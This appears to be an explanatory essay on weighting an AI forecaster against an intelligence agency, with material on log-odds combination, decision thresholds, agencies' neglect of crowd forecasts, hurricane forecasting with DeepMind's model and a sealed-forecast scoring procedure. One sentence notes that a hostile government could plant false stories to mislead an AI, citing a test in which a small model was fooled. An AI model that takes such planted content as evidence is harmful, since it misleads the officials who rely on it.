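These weights can add up to 1.2, unlike those in an ordinary average, because log-odds measure strength of evidence, and separate pieces of evidence add up. Extremizing can help for the same reason. If two sources start from even odds and interpret their evidence correctly, each should get a weight of 1 when they share no evidence, and their weights should add up to 1 when they have the same evidence. With weights of 0.7 and 0.5, two forecasts of 70% combine to 73%, which would suit two sources that share most of their evidence.

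The weights also correct for overconfidence and caution. Mandel and Barnes adjusted the cautious Canadian analysts' forecasts in a way that was equivalent to giving a single source a weight of 2.2.

The calculation above treats 50% as the neutral starting point, which is often wrong. If only 10% of similar crises have led to an attack, the agency's 30% is a warning too, because it is three times the base rate. The overseer should then measure both forecasts from the base rate, again in log-odds:

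combined = base rate + 0.7 × (AI − base rate) + 0.5 × (agency − base rate)

With the same weights, the chance of an attack rises from 63% to 73%. If the two sources had entirely separate evidence and each deserved a weight of 1, the chance would be 94%, higher than either forecast, because each would add its own evidence for an attack. An overseer should therefore ask what base rate the agency started from before taking its 30% forecast as reassuring. In a regression, the constant corrects for the base rate automatically if the past cases resemble the present one.

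Learned weights are the best policy when the record is long, because they can reproduce any of the others. For example, a weight of 1 for the AI and 0 for the agency is complete deference to the AI. With a short record, the estimated weights may be so inaccurate that equal weights would do better. Learned weights can also become outdated when a developer replaces its model or an agency loses an informant.

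### Keeping the experts' view until the AI proves itself

The case for making the AI prove itself first rests on three risks. Officials have long experience of their agency's mistakes and can question the people who made them, but they may not yet know how a new AI fails. Claims that an AI has outperformed experts are often exaggerated. A hostile government could also plant false stories for an AI to read, like the misleading articles that fooled the small model tested by Sarfati and colleagues.

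However, a strict standard could take years to meet if the AI's advantage is small. Until then, the overseer would be acting on the agency's 30% as if the AI's 80% contained no information. The overseer would also keep relying on a poor agency even when the AI is better.

In a milder version, the experts keep the final say but must explain any disagreement. Samotin and colleagues asked US national security officials whether analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and say why they disagreed with them. Sixty percent were in favour. One supporter thought it would stop officials from cherry-picking the analysis as it went up the chain of command. Opponents feared that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality, or resent it.

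### From a probability to a decision

The cost of a mistake should affect what the overseer does, but not what probability the overseer believes. Suppose that reinforcing a border costs $1 billion and would prevent $5 billion of damage if an attack came. Reinforcement is worthwhile whenever

chance of attack > cost of acting ÷ damage prevented

which here means above 20%. The AI's 80% and the agency's 30% both pass that threshold, so the overseer can reinforce the border without deciding which is right.

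If reinforcement cost $2.5 billion, the threshold would be 50%, so the combined probability of 63% would justify acting, although the agency's 30% alone would not. If it cost $3.5 billion, the threshold would be 70%. The combined probability would still be 63%, so the overseer should not reinforce, even though the AI's forecast alone would justify it.

The overseer should first work out the threshold for acting, because a disagreement only has to be settled if the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of it. Forecasters shouldn't adjust their probabilities for how bad a mistake would be. If an agency raises its forecast from 30% to 50% because a missed attack would be terrible, and the overseer lowers the threshold for the same reason, they count that harm twice.

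### Why US agencies hardly used their crowd forecasts

US agencies had accurate crowd forecasts for a decade but almost never cited them. One official estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the analysts' prediction market, the ICPM, while it ran. None of the officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use the ACE tournament's polls in a finished report.

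Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had produced or used intelligence, with a median of 12 years in government. Their jobs ranged from regional analyst to National Security Advisor. The researchers sorted their answers into five possible obstacles, and one answer could count towards several:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
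| Doubts or ignorance about accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

With only 25 interviewees, the order of the top three means little, since 60% is 15 people and 48% is 12. The gap between those three and the other two is too large to be chance. But most of the interviewees had links to forecasting projects, and the main question was how to make such projects permanent, which is not quite the same as why they had failed.

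On bureaucratic politics, several interviewees said that the forecasts had no owner. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, took over the ICPM for a while and then handed it back to IARPA, which decided that running a finished system was not its job as a research agency. Some analysts may also have seen the market as a threat. It gave junior and senior staff an equal say, and one interviewee thought that managers would fear a record of "where they were inaccurate".

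The lack of interest was partly reasonable. One official said that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether a chance is 20% or 40%, which is true whenever both numbers are on the same side of the threshold for acting. Others wanted explanations more than numbers. IFP quotes a superforecaster who recalled that Dominic Cummings, a senior adviser in the British government during the pandemic, found general explanations of what was happening more useful than forecasts.

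Many interviewees thought one senior official who asked to see the crowd forecasts could have overcome both the politics and the lack of interest. One interviewee suggested putting some of the forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, because other offices would then want the same attention for their own work.

Some doubts about the crowds' accuracy came from ignorance. One analyst, for example, had assumed that the ICPM's traders were bored people without real jobs. But some doubt was justified, because the evidence that the crowds were more accurate than the agencies was weaker than the crowds' promoters claimed.

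Only two people mentioned transparency, even though a market price comes without reasons. Samotin and colleagues suggest that officials might have cared more about it if they had used the forecasts more. When the researchers asked what information should accompany a crowd forecast, most answers were about the method behind it. An AI can explain its forecast, which might make officials more willing to consider it, but an explanation wouldn't make any office responsible for using the forecast.

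### How hurricane forecasters use an AI that often beats them

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts each storm's position and wind speed every six hours, up to five days ahead. After the season, it scores its own forecasts and those of the models it consults, using the same cases for both. The NHC also publishes the errors of its individual forecasts back to 1970, so anyone can check its record (National Hurricane Center, 2026).

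In 2025 the NHC's forecasters began using AI models during live storms, including one from Google DeepMind. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, give these average errors for that season, in nautical miles for a storm's track and knots for its wind speed:

| 2025 forecasts | NHC | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 3 days ahead | 81.4 | 66.5 |
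| Atlantic track, 5 days ahead | 168.5 | 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 3 days ahead | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 5 days ahead | 111.9 | 87.3 |
| Atlantic wind speed, 3 days ahead | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Atlantic wind speed, 5 days ahead | 20.4 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed, 3 days ahead | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed, 5 days ahead | 14.2 | 16.7 |

DeepMind was generally better at predicting where storms would go, and the NHC was as good or better at predicting how strong they would be. The NHC wrote in its report that DeepMind "slightly outperformed" it on Atlantic tracks up to three days ahead. DeepMind's track errors were 15% to 18% smaller than the NHC's at one to three days. The gap looks smaller on the skill measure the NHC prefers, which compares each forecast with a simple baseline (77% for DeepMind against 72% for the NHC at three days). Because the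 NHC publishes the errors, outsiders can judge the gap without relying on its wording.

The forecasters could consult DeepMind's model before issuing their own forecasts, although forecasts from some AI models arrived late. They could often have copied its track forecasts and done as well as it did, so they probably gave those forecasts too little weight. That was reasonable in the model's first season, when it had no record in live use. But copying its wind forecasts in the eastern Pacific would have made theirs worse. An overseer should likewise expect the right weight for an AI's judgment to vary with the kind of question.

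The NHC also consults a program called HCCA, which combines several models, weighted by their past performance. At three days, its average error for Atlantic tracks was 87.4 nautical miles, worse than the NHC's and much worse than DeepMind's. Weights learned from earlier seasons can be slow to reflect a new model's large advantage over the old ones.

DeepMind's lead in forecasting storm tracks continued in 2026. Up to 6 September, its track errors across the Atlantic and Pacific were as much as 30% smaller than the NHC's at five days, while the two were about equally accurate on wind speed, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that it was still ahead on tracks in mid-October. Most of this evidence comes from the Pacific, because the Atlantic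 had only 10 named storms and one hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

For Hurricane Isaias, the conventional models predicted landfall near Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models predicted Alabama or the Florida Panhandle. On 7 October the NHC moved its forecast east, giving more weight to DeepMind and HCCA but staying to the west of both, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). Two days later the storm came ashore at Destin, in the Panhandle. The NHC's director told NPR that its blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better than DeepMind's did (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

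The NHC also changes its forecasts gradually, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that jumps every six hours. DeepMind's track forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September, had much smaller errors than the NHC's but moved around far more. Local 10 says the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness. An overseer who makes the decisions could instead use the most accurate forecast at each moment and change a plan only when the forecast shifts a lot.

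Some hurricane experts dislike relying on a model they can't explain. "It makes us a little uncomfortable," Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami told Meszaros. The NHC uses the model anyway, because it can see how well the model performs. Unlike the ICPM, the NHC also has a single office that issues the forecasts, consults the models and answers for the results. Its 2025 report, for example, records that its two-day Atlantic track forecasts missed the official target, with an average error of 53.4 nautical miles against a goal of 52.

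Intelligence agencies can't fully copy this arrangement. Hurricane forecasters issue hundreds of forecasts a year that are later scored, and neither secrecy nor a government's response affects a hurricane's path. But an overseer with authority over an agency could create a smaller record of the same kind.

### A procedure for sealed forecasts

1. **Write shared questions.** Staff who work for neither side write about 20 questions a month with clear answers due within weeks or months. They include early signs of the events the overseer cares about most. Both sides must answer every question, so neither can skip the hard ones.

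2. **Seal the forecasts.** Both sides submit probabilities at the same hour, before seeing each other's. Each can also publish a digital fingerprint of its answer, a string of characters that would no longer match if anyone changed the forecast later. The sealed text should include some random characters, since otherwise an outsider could find the forecast by testing every percentage from 0 to 100.

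3. **Run the AI twice.** One copy uses only public information. A second, on a classified network, also gets the agency's file. Comparing the two shows how much of a disagreement comes from secret evidence. The interviewees in Samotin and colleagues' study were divided about where crowd forecasting should take place. Of the 18 who answered, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, three only a classified one and six wanted both.

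4. **Open the forecasts and discuss them.** When the forecasts are far apart, each side writes a short explanation and may revise its number. The original and revised forecasts get separate scores, because the revised ones are no longer independent.

5. **Have an auditor with clearance keep the scores.** The auditor decides what happened, including on secret questions, and can publish the totals without revealing the questions. A second auditor from outside the agency's profession should check a sample, in case the first shares the analysts' assumptions.

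6. **Score the disagreements.** The auditor reports results for all the questions and for those on which the forecasts were at least 20 points apart. Where there are enough cases, the auditor also separates them by subject and by which side was higher. If the forecasts differ that much on one question in six, 240 questions a year will produce 40 disagreements.

7. **Shift the weights by a rule fixed in advance.** The overseer can begin with equal weights and decide how many disagreements that starting point is worth, for example 100. After *n* disagreements,

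new weight = (100 × starting weight + *n* × weight estimated from the record) ÷ (100 + *n*)

Suppose both weights start at 0.5, and after 50 disagreements the record suggests 0.8 for the AI and 0.4 for the agency. The new weights are 0.60 and about 0.47. If the AI forecasts 80% and the agency 30%, the combined forecast rises from 57% to 61%, with 50% as the neutral point. Both sides can see in advance how the scores will change their influence, and neither gains or loses all of it through one lucky result.

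The overseer should reduce *n*, perhaps by half, when the developer replaces its model, because the old record only partly applies to the new system. The overseer should do the same if the agency loses an important source.

Overseers will sometimes want to depart from the combined forecast, and they may have good reasons. Before they do, they should write down their own probability so that the auditor can score it too.
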